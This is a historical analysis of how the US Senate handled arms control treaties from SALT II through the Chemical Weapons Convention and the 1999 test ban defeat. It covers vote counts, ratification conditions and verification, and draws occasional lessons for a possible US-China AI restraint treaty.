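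The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in the last week of December. On January 3, 1980, Carter wrote to Byrd asking him to "delay consideration of the SALT II treaty on the Senate floor". The White House (1980) said that Carter still believed ratification was in the national interest but that the invasion had made consideration "inappropriate at this time". The delay would last while he and Congress assessed what the Soviet Union was doing and why.

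Carter did not withdraw the treaty, though many later accounts, including the one by Kreps and colleagues, say he did. Mohr (1980) reported in the New York Times article *Arms Pact Outlook Called Dim Anyway* that both Carter and Byrd stressed that the treaty remained on the Senate's calendar. Senate Democrats had reportedly urged Carter to ask for a delay partly so that Republicans could not claim to have forced a withdrawal.

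The documents from Carter's last year in office record no later withdrawal. In May 1980, presidential candidate Ronald Reagan was still saying that the treaty "should be withdrawn". In his 1980 message to Congress on arms control, in the American Presidency Project's collection, Carter again described only a request for delay. When that Congress ended in January 1981, the treaty would have gone back to the Foreign Relations Committee. The Senate never approved it, and it is unclear whether anyone later took a formal step to dispose of it.

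The way Carter presented the treaty had made it more vulnerable to events like the invasion of Afghanistan. In January 1979 he said it would lay "a basis for increased friendship" with the Soviet Union, according to *SALT II*, a collection of quotations from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group. His administration also maintained that senators should judge the treaty separately from Soviet behavior abroad. It was hard to hold both positions after the invasion, and Baker said the administration had now embraced the link between the treaty and Soviet behavior. A president who presented an AI restraint treaty as useful even with a hostile China would be in less trouble if a crisis over Taiwan came before the vote.

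### Was the treaty already short of 67 votes?

Early estimates put Senate support for the treaty well below the two-thirds it needed. Time's *Coming Closer to SALT II*, written before negotiations ended, estimated that some 40 senators were generally in favor and at least 20 firmly against. In November 1978 Madeleine Albright, who handled relations with Congress for the National Security Council, told Brzezinski that the administration had to keep every vote it had and win over 20 of the 24 undecided senators. That implies about 47 in favor and 29 opposed, so opponents needed only five of the undecided to block the treaty.

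Such counts were rough. A White House list of likely votes leaked to the Chicago Sun-Times in December 1978, and Senator-elect Max Baucus of Montana called to complain that it listed him as a firm supporter. At a meeting a few days later, White House staff disowned the list and worried that opponents had all the initiative, according to the CIA's record, *14 December White House Meeting on SALT* (1978).

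A year later, the treaty's prospects had not clearly improved. In late November 1979, FAS reported that the administration was trying to secure about 53 firm votes, enough to defeat killer amendments by simple majority, and might not be able to reach two-thirds. Mohr wrote that informal polls of uncommitted senators, including one by the New York Times, had shown that defeat was a serious possibility even before the crises in Iran and Afghanistan. The 19 senators who wrote to Carter in December were more than half of the 34 needed to block the treaty, though not all of them were committed opponents. Woolf (2015), writing for the Congressional Research Service in *Renegotiating Arms Control Agreements*, judged that support was probably too weak even without the invasion of Afghanistan.

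The political scientist Dan Caldwell, cited by Kreps and colleagues, concluded instead that the Senate would have approved SALT II if it had voted in mid or late August, before the Cuban dispute. He may be right about the mood, but the Foreign Relations Committee did not start marking up the treaty until October, so an August vote would have meant skipping most of the committee's work. The evidence that the treaty still had a chance in the autumn is stronger. After Nunn began bargaining, one conservative opponent told the Washington Post, "I smell ratification". FAS expected Carter to win the last votes by accepting a few amendments that Moscow could tolerate.

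SALT II was probably short of 67 committed votes in every count. But a count of committed votes understates a treaty's support while the president is still making offers, because an undecided senator gives up leverage by declaring early. Byrd said in 1979 that the outcome might be impossible to predict because some senators would not declare their positions until they voted. The invasion of Afghanistan ended the bargaining. By the first week of January 1980, according to Mohr, there was wide agreement that the Senate would reject the treaty if it came to a vote soon.

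### Keeping to the limits without ratification

In 1980 Carter announced that the United States would comply with SALT II as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a similar statement. Signing the treaty had already obliged both governments not to defeat its purpose. After losing the election, Carter met Reagan on November 20 and, according to the Office of the Historian, listed the advantages of honoring the treaty's terms.

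Reagan had called the treaty "fatally flawed" and had argued in 1980 that observing it before ratification would break a 1961 law on arms control. Three Republican senators reminded him of that argument in *Letter to Ronald Reagan from James A. McClure, Malcolm Wallop, Steve Symms*. As president he observed the treaty anyway, and in May 1982 he said he would do nothing to undercut the SALT agreements if the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. According to the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, Reagan declared in 1984 and 1985 that Moscow had violated its commitment, yet in June 1985 he extended the policy past the date when the treaty would have expired. On May 26, 1986, he announced that the SALT limits would no longer govern American forces.

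The United States exceeded the 1,320 ceiling on November 28, 1986, when its 131st B-52 bomber equipped with cruise missiles entered service. The Los Angeles Times' *57 Senators Urge Reagan to Return to Limits of SALT II* reported that 47 Democrats and ten Republicans had signed a letter warning that the breach invited the Soviet Union to exceed the limits too. The signers were a majority of the Senate but ten short of the number needed to approve the treaty. They could not compel Reagan to observe the limits, because only his own promise had committed the United States to them.

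The limits lasted as long as they did partly because they restricted little. Soviet ballistic missile warheads rose from about 5,000 to more than 9,000 after SALT II was signed, according to a Reagan administration statement in the American Presidency Project's collection. The ceilings allowed much of that growth because they left room to put more warheads on permitted launchers. The administration also judged that, without SALT II, Soviet forces would not necessarily grow much beyond what Moscow already planned. Reagan's officials had an interest in playing down an agreement he was leaving, but if they were right, the treaty mostly recorded what the Soviet Union intended to do anyway. It may still have been useful because it gave both sides a common set of numbers for checking each other.

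A president who tried to handle a stalled AI restraint treaty the same way, by exchanging public pledges with Beijing and waiting for a better Senate, would lack two things that helped SALT II. Satellites could count missile silos and bombers, but a large training run inside an ordinary data center is much harder to see. The two governments also owned the weapons, so Reagan could keep to the ceilings by retiring submarines and missiles. Private companies own most advanced American AI systems, and a president who wanted to hold those companies to an unratified treaty would need their cooperation or a law from Congress.

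## Treaties that passed, 1987 to 1997: INF, START and the Chemical Weapons Convention

Between May 1988 and April 1997 the Senate approved the four treaties below. The three on nuclear weapons passed almost unanimously. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened private companies to international inspectors, nearly failed to reach a vote, and 26 senators voted against it.

| Treaty | What it required | Senate vote | Result |
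|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | No American or Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers | 93 to 5, 1988 | Took effect in 1988 |
| START I | Cuts in long-range nuclear forces | 93 to 6, 1992 | Took effect in 1994 |
| START II | Deeper cuts, and no land-based missiles with several warheads | 87 to 4, 1996 | Never took effect |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | No chemical weapons, and inspection of chemical plants | 74 to 26, 1997 | Took effect in 1997 |

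### Reagan's negotiators and the Senate's observers

Ronald Reagan had campaigned against SALT II and then built up American forces, so few senators could accuse him of trusting Moscow too easily. He also included well-known hawks in the talks that opened in Geneva in March 1985. John Tower, a former chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, was the negotiator on long-range weapons, according to a document in the Reagan Library. His selection encouraged hard-liners. Paul Nitze, who had led the opposition to SALT II, became a special adviser.

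The Senate sent its own observers to the arms talks with the Soviets. Its Republican leader, Bob Dole, and its Democratic leader, Robert Byrd, proposed a bipartisan team, and the Senate agreed unanimously on January 3, 1985, according to *Dole, Byrd Select Senate Observers for Arms Talks with Soviets* (1985), a release from Dole's office. The Arms Control Observer Group had 12 members, six from each party, counting the two leaders. They ranged from Edward Kennedy to Malcolm Wallop, who had challenged Reagan for observing SALT II.

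Observers could question the American negotiators in confidence and meet Soviet delegates informally, and they held closed briefings for other senators. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Evolution of the Senate Arms Control Observer Group*, the Foreign Relations Committee had previously mastered a treaty while most senators began to study it only after the negotiations had ended. SALT II and two treaties on underground nuclear explosions had stalled in the Senate during the 1970s, and the group's founders wanted senators to understand the next agreement before voting on it.

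It is hard to say how many votes this won. The Federation points out that the group was most active when both parties favored arms control anyway. A participant in the INF talks recalled in The Foreign Service Journal (2012) that the negotiators had cultivated a core group of senators throughout. He also noted that 1988 was an election year and that Republicans wanted a treaty to show that Reagan's military spending had produced results.

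### The INF Treaty: inspection and meaning

In October 1985 Senator Steve Symms, an Idaho Republican, warned Reagan that no new treaty with Moscow could win two-thirds of the Senate until the Soviet Union stopped violating the old ones. Symms counted 32 violations of the SALT agreements in his *Letter from Steve Symms to the President* (1985). Less than three years later, 93 senators voted for the INF Treaty, which eliminated intermediate-range nuclear forces.

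Unlike SALT II, the INF Treaty put American inspectors inside the Soviet Union. They counted missiles at declared bases, watched Soviet crews destroy them, and could return to those sites at short notice for 13 years. Soviet inspectors had the same rights in the United States. The United States also stationed inspectors outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, which made a permitted missile that resembled a banned one. The Soviet Union stationed its inspectors outside a missile factory in Magna, Utah, that belonged to a private contractor, Hercules.

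The INF Treaty made inspection easier by banning a whole class of missiles. Once the deadline for destroying them had passed, finding a single one would prove a breach, whereas under a ceiling like those in SALT II, inspectors would have to count everything the ceiling covered.

Nitze told the Senate that verification was effective if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side any benefit from it. By this standard, a few hidden missiles would not be grounds for rejecting a treaty unless they changed the military balance. Senators could still disagree about which violations were significant and how quickly the country could respond. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the treaty "militarily sufficient and adequately verifiable", according to Time's *Missiles INF Faces a Final Hurdle*.

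After the dispute over the ABM Treaty, many senators worried more about whether a later president would keep to the INF Treaty as officials had described it. In 1985 the Reagan administration had cited the classified record of the ABM negotiations to claim a right to test space-based defenses that used new technologies such as lasers. Sam Nunn, by then chairman of the Armed Services Committee, rejected the administration's reading. The Congressional Record's *Arms Control* index shows that he published a 24-page analysis of the question in May 1987.

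Democrats used the INF hearings to prevent a repetition. Joseph Biden had Secretary of State George Shultz present a detailed history of the negotiations, and Nunn invited the Soviet government to speak up if it disagreed with what American officials were telling the Senate. The Senate then attached the condition that holds presidents to the shared understanding of the treaty at the time of consent, so a president who wanted a different meaning would have to come back to Congress.

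This became known as the Biden Amendment. The Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification* reports that the Senate included it in every later arms control treaty it approved up to 1997. By 1996 the Senate had declared that the same principle governed all treaties. The condition meant that a doubtful senator could gain something lasting by asking a precise question at a hearing.

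### START I and START II

START I grew out of Reagan's proposals for deep cuts in long-range weapons, and President George H. W. Bush signed it in 1991. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed START II on January 3, 1993. It would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads, the weapons Nitze had warned about in 1979.

The Senate took three years to approve START II and added conditions to keep the United States from disarming alone. According to the Congressional Record (1996), the treaty would not bind the United States until the Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, had acted. Until then, the president could not cut forces below the START I plans without consulting the Senate and submitting a finding that the cuts served national security. The Senate's resolution also committed the country to keeping its nuclear forces safe and reliable.

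The Duma did not approve START II until 2000, and Russia would not take the final step until the United States accepted agreements related to the ABM Treaty. Those agreements never took effect. The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002, and Russia declared the next day that START II no longer bound it. START II, which the Senate had approved with 87 votes, therefore led to no Russian cuts. In 1997, the delay in Moscow had already given opponents of the Chemical Weapons Convention an argument.

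### The chemical convention's false start

The Chemical Weapons Convention should have been easier to approve than a nuclear treaty. Reagan's administration began work on it, Bush's signed it in January 1993, and Bill Clinton sent it to the Senate that November. In 1985, Congress had ordered the destruction of the American stockpile. The Joint Chiefs supported the ban, which would require other countries to give up a weapon the United States was giving up anyway.

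In April 1996 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved the convention by 13 to 5. *Senate Executive Report 104-33* recommended consent with 7 conditions and 11 declarations. The full Senate was due to vote in September, two months before the presidential election.

Dole, now the Republican candidate for president, then wrote to Trent Lott, his successor as majority leader, expressing reservations about the convention. Moderate Republicans began to withdraw their support, and the administration asked the Senate to postpone the vote. In *An Invitation to Struggle*, Bower (2008) attributes the failure partly to election politics and partly to White House complacency. Officials had treated approval as a formality while Frank Gaffney, a former Reagan official, kept sending senators papers that attacked the convention as unverifiable and expensive.

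### What Helms and Lott obtained

When a new Congress began in January 1997, the convention went back to the Foreign Relations Committee. Its chairman, Jesse Helms, opposed the convention and would not release it without concessions on other issues. According to Bower, he asked for United Nations reform, a restructured State Department, missile defense legislation, and Senate action on changes to two other arms treaties.

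Clinton had a deadline because the convention would take effect on April 29 whether or not the United States joined. A country that stayed out would have no seat on the council that settled the inspection procedures, and its citizens could not become inspectors. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a Heritage Foundation analysis, Spring (1997) nevertheless called the deadline artificial.

On April 17 the Senate agreed unanimously to hold a vote. The next day Clinton announced a plan to merge the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the US Information Agency into the State Department, which Helms had long sought. Congress enacted the merger in 1998, so the arms control agency, whose staff had campaigned for the convention, lost its independence soon after the convention passed. Clinton's first secretary of state had also favored consolidation, so Helms wasn't solely responsible for it,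 but the timing suggests that the treaty at least hastened it.

The agreement of April 17 took the convention out of Helms's committee without another committee vote. Helms still submitted the resolution of ratification himself. It contained 33 conditions, 28 of which senators and administration officials had settled over months of talks. In the Congressional Record (1997), Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan contrasted their patience with Woodrow Wilson's refusal to make modest concessions over the Treaty of Versailles.

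Four of the disputed conditions would have kept the United States out, at least past the deadline. They required the president to certify, before ratifying, that:

- Russia had ratified the convention, complied with earlier agreements and ended its chemical weapons work.
- Every country with an offensive chemical weapons program, including North Korea, Libya and Iraq, had ratified.
- The parties had agreed to delete Article X, on defensive assistance, and amend Article XI, on chemical trade.
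- The United States could verify compliance effectively.

The remaining condition would have barred any inspector who came from a country that had supported terrorism or broken American nonproliferation law. Supporters of the convention expected other governments to respond by rejecting American inspectors.

The rules allowed senators to strike these five conditions but not to offer milder substitutes. The Senate struck all five, each by a simple majority. The 45 Democrats needed only a few Republican votes to strike a condition, compared with 22 to approve the treaty.

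Rod Grams, a Minnesota Republican, had promised to vote for the convention if all 33 conditions survived. In a speech reported in the Congressional Record (1997), he asked why Russia would follow an American lead on chemical weapons when it still had not ratified START II. Supporters, including Edward Rowny, the general who had resigned over SALT II, answered that staying out would give Russian hard-liners an excuse to do the same. Russia ratified the convention that November, which supported their argument.

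Lott's vote was still uncertain in the final week. On Sunday, April 20, he told the administration he feared that other countries would use Articles X and XI to spread chemical weapons technology. On the day of the vote, Clinton (1997) promised in *Clinton Letter to Trent Lott on Chemical Weapons* to consult Congress and be prepared to withdraw from the convention if transfers under either article endangered American security by spreading chemical weapons. He gave the same assurance for transfers that badly weakened American troops' protection against chemical weapons or wrecked existing export controls.

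Clinton conceded very little in the letter. The convention already allowed withdrawal, and his spokesman agreed that he would expect any president to leave a treaty that harmed the national interest, according to the White House's *Chemical Weapons Convention* briefing. But the letter gave Lott a written answer to cite to other Republicans, and he voted yes. All 45 Democrats and 28 other Republicans also voted yes, but Grams did not, according to the National Center for Public Policy Research's *How Each Senator Voted on the Chemical Weapons Treaty* (1997). If eight of the 29 Republican supporters had voted no, the convention would have failed. Lott may have persuaded that many, though Dole, who had reversed himself again, and the moderate Republican Richard Lugar were also working for it.

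### The 28 conditions

The agreed conditions were almost as long as the convention itself. The table groups the main ones, using the resolution text published for the U.S. Senate (1997).

| Concern | What the Senate required or declared |
|---|---|
| Cost | A $25 million cap on regular annual dues, adjusted for inflation |
| Management | An independent oversight office in the new inspection organization, or the loss of half the American dues |
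| Chemical exports | A yearly certification that the Australia Group, an informal club of exporting countries, still maintained effective controls |
| Military readiness | Better chemical defenses, and a general officer to oversee the Army Chemical School |
| Tear gas | Freedom to use it in peacekeeping and some other operations |
| Cheating | Four briefings a year, and consultation with the Senate if a serious violation lasted more than a year |
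| Private firms | Search warrants, analysis of samples in the United States, and penalties for leaked business secrets |
| Senate powers | A vote on any amendment to the convention, and a declaration that major arms limits should come only as treaties |

The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids reservations. The Senate asserted its right to make them anyway but did not use it, and no condition required other parties to change the text. Under the condition on exports, however, every government in the Australia Group had to confirm at a high level that it would keep its export controls. Clinton had all the confirmations by the day of the vote. A Senate condition can thus secure new promises from allies who already agree with its aim, without reopening the treaty.

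The tear gas condition changed policy more directly. Grams said the administration had long held that the convention would stop troops from using tear gas to rescue downed pilots. The administration gave up that position before the vote. The Arms Control Association warned that some parties to the convention might find the American reading inconsistent with its ban on using such agents "as a method of warfare". It also noted that the United States could eventually lose its vote in the organization that implements the convention if it withheld dues.

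One condition recorded the intelligence agencies' "low level of confidence" that they could monitor compliance. This was a serious weakness by Nitze's test, and opponents said so. Chemical weapons are easier to hide than missiles, and ordinary factories can make some of their ingredients. Supporters argued that inspections would still reveal more than the United States could learn without them. The case for accepting imperfect verification was stronger than in nuclear arms control, because the United States was destroying its chemical weapons regardless of what other countries did.

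Clinton accepted all 28 conditions, and in *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) he promised to implement them while preserving his constitutional authority. He sent Congress the required certifications on April 25 and ratified the convention the same day. The committee's 1996 version of the resolution had only 18 conditions and declarations, so waiting for a better moment probably led the Senate to attach more conditions to its approval.

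### Why chemical companies accepted inspection

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade group, endorsed the convention and lobbied undecided senators. Member companies would have to report on their chemicals and admit inspectors, but they would lose business if the United States stayed out.

The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts trade with countries that do not join. If the United States had stayed out, American exporters would have needed certificates from their buyers for some chemicals from April 29, 1997, and three years later would have been barred from trading certain chemicals with members. Senator Paul Wellstone told the Senate that companies could lose as much as $600 million in sales. The United States had pressed for these restrictions to push hostile governments into joining, according to the Congressional Record (1997).

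Chemical manufacturers had also worked with the negotiators to make the inspection rules workable for their plants, and they did not want the public to associate them with poison gas. Their support weakened the claim that inspections would ruin American business. No comparable business lobby supported the nuclear test ban that the Senate rejected in 1999.

The Chemical Weapons Convention penalized countries that did not join, so companies had a commercial reason to want the United States to join. A treaty that only restricted what companies could make would not have given them that reason.

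### Warrants, trade secrets and the right to refuse

The convention allows routine inspections of declared plants and challenge inspections, in which one member asks inspectors to investigate a suspected violation anywhere in another member's territory. Both kinds of inspection raised a problem under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people and businesses against unreasonable searches.

The Senate responded by requiring a warrant whenever an owner refused entry. For a routine inspection, the government would seek an administrative warrant from a magistrate judge. A challenge inspection required a criminal search warrant, based on probable cause and describing the place and the items sought. This standard is harder to meet, and a foreign government's accusation might not satisfy a judge. The convention makes some allowance for this by requiring the inspected country to give the greatest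 access it can, taking account of its constitutional rules on searches and property.

Trade secrets needed different protection. Agreements with each regularly inspected plant would specify what inspectors could see there. During a challenge inspection, companies could use "managed access," which let them cover equipment, remove papers, and limit how many inspectors entered an area and for how long. Employees did not have to answer questions unrelated to compliance. The government could also reject individual inspectors the organization proposed.

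Senators also required the president to seek a waiver of an inspector's legal immunity if the inspector willfully disclosed an American company's secrets and caused it a loss. Without a waiver or a settlement that satisfied the company, the United States would withhold half its annual dues. In December 1997 Clinton certified that the convention's limits on the most dangerous chemicals were not significantly harming American firms, but inspectors had not yet begun visiting commercial plants.

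Those visits had to wait for an ordinary law, the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act, which Congress passed only in October 1998, 18 months after the Senate's vote. Industry inspections began in 2000. The act lets the president refuse any inspection that the president decides may threaten national security. It also writes into law the Senate's ban on sending samples to foreign laboratories.

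The convention itself gives members no such right to refuse. Its executive council can stop a challenge inspection, but only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. Arms control specialists therefore criticized the American exemption because they thought it encouraged other governments to claim the same one. If Russia or Iran kept all its samples at home, independent laboratories could not check the results. Supporters of the convention had reasoned similarly in 1997 when they argued against barring inspectors by nationality.

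The defense of the exemptions is that the law allows the president to refuse an inspection but does not require it, and a president who refused without good reason would invite the retaliation critics feared. Warrants also protect inspections, since a company might otherwise persuade a court to stop them. This defense is stronger for warrants than for the national security exemption, because an independent judge decides on a warrant, while the president alone decides what threatens national security. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so the exemption's most sensitive use went untested. A similar clause in an AI restraint treaty could matter much sooner if inspectors needed access to companies that also worked for the military.

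## The defeat of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1999

On October 13, 1999, the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty by a vote of 51 to 48. It had never before voted down an arms control treaty, according to CBS News' *Nuclear Test Ban Fallout*. Bill Clinton was president and Republicans held 55 seats, as in April 1997, when the Senate voted on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Twenty-nine Republicans voted for that treaty, but only four voted for the test ban.

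### A ban with no lower limit

The 1963 test ban had left underground explosions legal. The new treaty prohibited every nuclear explosion, however small, in every environment and indefinitely. Negotiators worked on it in Geneva from January 1994 to August 1996. When India blocked consensus there, Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 to 3. Clinton was the first to sign, on September 24, 1996.

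The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. The United States applies a "zero-yield" standard, which rules out any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. Laboratories may still run subcritical experiments, which do not produce one.

A network of 321 monitoring stations would detect seismic waves, underwater sound, low-frequency sound in the air and radioactive material. Members could ask for on-site inspections. A member could withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests. The treaty would take effect only after 44 named countries had ratified it, and it allowed no reservations to its articles.

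Clinton offered the Senate six safeguards, which he had announced in August 1995, more than a year before the signing. His message in the U.S. Senate's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* (1997) lists them:

- a Stockpile Stewardship program to keep warheads safe and reliable without nuclear explosions
- modern weapons laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists
- the ability to resume testing if the treaty ceased to bind the United States
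- research to improve monitoring
- better intelligence on other countries' nuclear weapons
- a readiness to withdraw from the treaty if the secretaries of defense and energy could no longer certify a critical type of warhead

The list resembled the one the Joint Chiefs of Staff had obtained in 1963, except that laboratory work replaced underground tests. The stewardship program spent about $4.5 billion a year on supercomputer simulations, laser experiments and tests of warhead components.

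Clinton had started the stewardship program in 1993 because the United States had stopped testing the year before, and the laboratories would need it whether or not the Senate approved the treaty. This weakened the program as a side-payment, because a senator who valued it could vote against the treaty and still expect to keep it.

### Two years in committee

Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in September 1997. Jesse Helms, still chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to take it up until Clinton submitted the protocols to the ABM Treaty and the Kyoto Protocol on global warming. His committee held no hearing on the test ban for two years. A Governmental Affairs subcommittee held one in March 1998, published as the U.S. Senate's *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998), but the subcommittee had no power to send the treaty to the floor.

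Helms had used the same tactic against the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that time Clinton faced a deadline. The test ban could not take effect without American ratification, so the White House had less reason to hurry or to meet Helms's demands.

In the spring of 1999, Senator Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican, and a few colleagues began counting likely opponents of the treaty, avoiding senators who might reveal the effort. Their staff prepared briefing books and arranged meetings with critics such as James Schlesinger, a former secretary of both defense and energy. By the end of September, Kyl's group had 42 Republicans pledged to vote no. That left at most 58 possible yes votes, nine short of the 67 the treaty would need if everyone voted.

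The Democrats did not know this. On July 20 all 45 of them signed a letter asking for hearings and action before a conference on the treaty that autumn. *How The US Senate Rejected CTBT Ratification* (Kimball 1999), written by an advocate of the treaty, reports that in September supporters thought they needed about 15 of some 20 to 25 undecided senators. Kyl must already have had pledges from many of those senators.

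In early September, Byron Dorgan, a North Dakota Democrat, threatened to sit on the Senate floor "like a potted plant" and object to routine business until the Senate dealt with the treaty. On September 22 Democratic leaders met Clinton's national security adviser, Samuel Berger, and agreed to press for a nonbinding resolution calling for a vote by March 31, 2000. They discussed whether Majority Leader Trent Lott might respond by scheduling a vote at short notice and decided he probably would not.

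### Why Democrats accepted Lott's terms

Lott did so a week later. He and Helms proposed a vote on October 7 after ten hours of debate. When Democrats objected, Helms said in the Congressional Record that he was "absolutely astonished" they would refuse the vote they had been demanding. On October 1 the Democrats accepted a slightly better offer of 14 hours of debate and a vote as early as October 12. The schedule allowed three hearings in Armed Services and one in Foreign Relations.

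White House staff had advised the Democratic leaders to refuse a vote. They thought winning enough Republicans would take long, private negotiations over conditions, as it had in 1997. But Senate Democrats had spent months calling for a vote, so refusing one would have been embarrassing. They also believed Helms would otherwise hold the treaty until at least 2001. Joseph Biden, the senior Democrat on Foreign Relations, asked whether it was better to die "with no one knowing who shot you" or to let the world see who did it.

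Some Democrats still hoped to win. A poll in June had found 82 percent of Americans in favor of approval, including 80 percent of Republicans, and Biden thought some opponents might hesitate to cast the deciding vote against such a popular treaty. Other Democrats expected a majority but not two-thirds, a result they could use in the 2000 elections. Bower points out that senators risk little by defying public opinion on arms control, because voters find the subject technical and rarely punish senators over it.

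### The failed postponement

By October 5 senators of both parties were telling Clinton he would lose the vote. On October 11 he wrote to the Senate asking it to postpone the vote. The next day 62 senators, 24 of them Republicans, asked Senate leaders to put it off until the next Congress, which would begin in January 2001.

The Senate had scheduled the vote by unanimous consent, so changing the arrangement required unanimous consent too, not just a majority. Kyl, Helms and several others objected. They wanted Clinton to promise in writing that he would not seek approval again during his presidency. He refused because events abroad might make ratification urgent. Kimball adds that such a promise might have weakened the legal argument that the United States, as a signatory, still had to respect the treaty's purpose. Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader, offered not to reschedule the vote "absent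 unforeseen changes in the international situation", but the objectors rejected that too.

The Senate could also have avoided the vote by rejecting Lott's procedural motion to resume the debate on October 13. The motion needed a simple majority, so it would have failed if five Republicans had joined the 45 Democrats. All 55 Republicans voted for it, including the 24 who had asked for a delay and the four who would support the treaty that evening. John Warner of Virginia, who had organized the letter with Daniel Patrick Moynihan, said afterwards that senators should not have to challenge their own leader.

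The four Republican supporters were John Chafee, James Jeffords, Arlen Specter and Gordon Smith. Every Democrat voted yes except Robert Byrd, who answered "present" and complained that the Senate had abdicated its duty to examine the treaty. With 99 senators voting, approval required 66 votes, so the treaty fell 18 short.

### Could a country hide a small test?

A country can weaken the seismic signal of an underground explosion by decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large cavity where it does not press against the rock. In his 1997 message, Clinton conceded that officials had identified "several conceivable CTBT evasion scenarios". He still called the treaty effectively verifiable, because the United States could tell whether the ban was deterring explosions big or frequent enough to damage US security, and could respond. He also judged that any tests the United States missed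 would not undermine its deterrence.

Paul Robinson, director of Sandia National Laboratories, told the Armed Services hearings in October 1999 that if the United States kept strictly to zero yield while other countries tested up to the limit of detection, "we will be at an intolerable disadvantage". But the American Geophysical Union and the Seismological Society of America assured senators that the monitoring network would detect secret testing.

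The network could catch any large explosion and still miss the very small ones that worried Robinson. The Arms Control Association argued that the United States would be safer if cheaters could risk only a few small tests than if every country could test freely at any size. That is a good answer unless small tests were worth much more to other countries than to the United States, which had already conducted more than 1,000 tests and had less left to learn.

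Since 2019 the State Department has said that Russia conducted weapons experiments with a yield above zero, and it has questioned whether China keeps to the zero-yield standard. Both governments deny testing. The alleged experiments would have been so small that the international network could hardly have detected them. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports an experiment meant to help the United States detect the kind of hidden test that China is accused of conducting. Scientists set off chemical explosives with radioactive tracers in a Nevada tunnel and used the measurements to check their models, according to *США провели учения по поиску слабых ядерных взрывов* (Moskovsky Komsomolets, 2026).

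Robinson was right that it would be hard to rule out very small tests, but the public accusations do not establish whether such tests could produce an intolerable disadvantage. Rejecting the treaty did not make hidden tests easier to find. The Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026) notes that on-site inspections become available only when the treaty takes effect. American approval alone would not have put it into effect, since only 26 of the 44 required countries had ratified it by then, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Rebuffs Clinton, Rejects Treaty to Ban Nuclear Testing*.

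A total ban had helped inspectors under the INF Treaty, but missiles are durable objects. A total ban helps less when the forbidden act is brief and can be very small, as a nuclear test can. An AI restraint treaty that banned a type of research at any scale would have the same problem. A treaty that banned only training runs above a set amount of computing power could set the limit high enough for inspectors to have a reasonable chance of noticing a violation.

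### Would the warheads stay reliable?

When Clinton visited Los Alamos in February 1998, the directors of the three weapons laboratories said that stewardship would let them maintain the deterrent without testing. Their testimony in October 1999 was more guarded. Bruce Tarter, the director of Lawrence Livermore, called the program "an excellent bet" but "not a sure thing" and worried about attracting top scientists. Opponents quoted the directors' doubts on the Senate floor the next day. Kimball stresses that the directors also told the committee they were "confident" they could maintain the arsenal.

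It is unclear why the directors' tone changed. As scientists, they may have been unwilling to promise certainty under questioning. They may also have seen that the treaty would fail and that the party controlling their budgets opposed it.

Other experts were also divided. Six Republican former defense secretaries wrote that confidence in the weapons would inevitably decline without tests. The serving military leadership and four former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs supported the treaty, and 32 Nobel laureates in physics said the country could keep its weapons reliable without testing. This support did not reassure enough senators once the people responsible for the warheads had expressed doubts. Senators judging an AI restraint treaty might similarly depend on the judgment of AI companies' scientists.

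Experience since 1999 favors the treaty's supporters on whether warheads can be kept reliable without explosive testing. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since September 1992. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025), the country has conducted 34 subcritical experiments in that time, and the laboratory directors assess the stockpile every year. In August 2024 the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads, said there were "no technical reasons" to test.

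This is strong evidence but not proof, because the laboratories that run the program also judge its results. Some analysts expect that new warhead designs could lead to demands for explosive tests. Tarter accurately described the program as a good but uncertain bet, and it has worked so far.

### Why it failed when the chemical convention passed

Clinton blamed the defeat on "reckless partisanship", and several newspapers agreed, according to The Nation's *The Unthinkable*. Lott replied that the vote "was about the substance of the treaty". Partisanship alone cannot explain the defeat, because the same two parties had produced a different result 30 months earlier.

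| | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | Test ban, 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans in favor | 29 of 55 | 4 of 55 |
| Conditions | 28 that both sides had settled over months | 6 that Democrats proposed |
| Deadline | The convention would take effect without the United States | None |
| Business support | The chemical industry lobbied for it | No comparable lobby |
| Military cost | The United States was already destroying the weapons | A permanent end to testing weapons it meant to keep |
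| Richard Lugar | Won over undecided Republicans | Voted no |

Relations between Clinton and the Republicans had worsened in between. The House had impeached him, and the Senate had acquitted him early in 1999. Bower and Kimball both think many Republicans wanted to punish a president they despised. Lott had also angered conservatives by voting for the chemical convention, and he told Democrats he would not risk that again. This helps explain why even the Republicans who wanted a delay backed Lott on the procedural motion.

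Distrust of Clinton explains Lugar's vote less well, since he did not oppose arms control in general and objected to the test ban on its merits. He also regretted that the Senate was taking it up in an "abrupt and truncated manner". A Los Angeles Times opinion article from the time, *Arms Control to Suit a New World*, likewise argued that the treaty failed because the end of the Cold War had changed strategic conditions, not because senators were isolationists.

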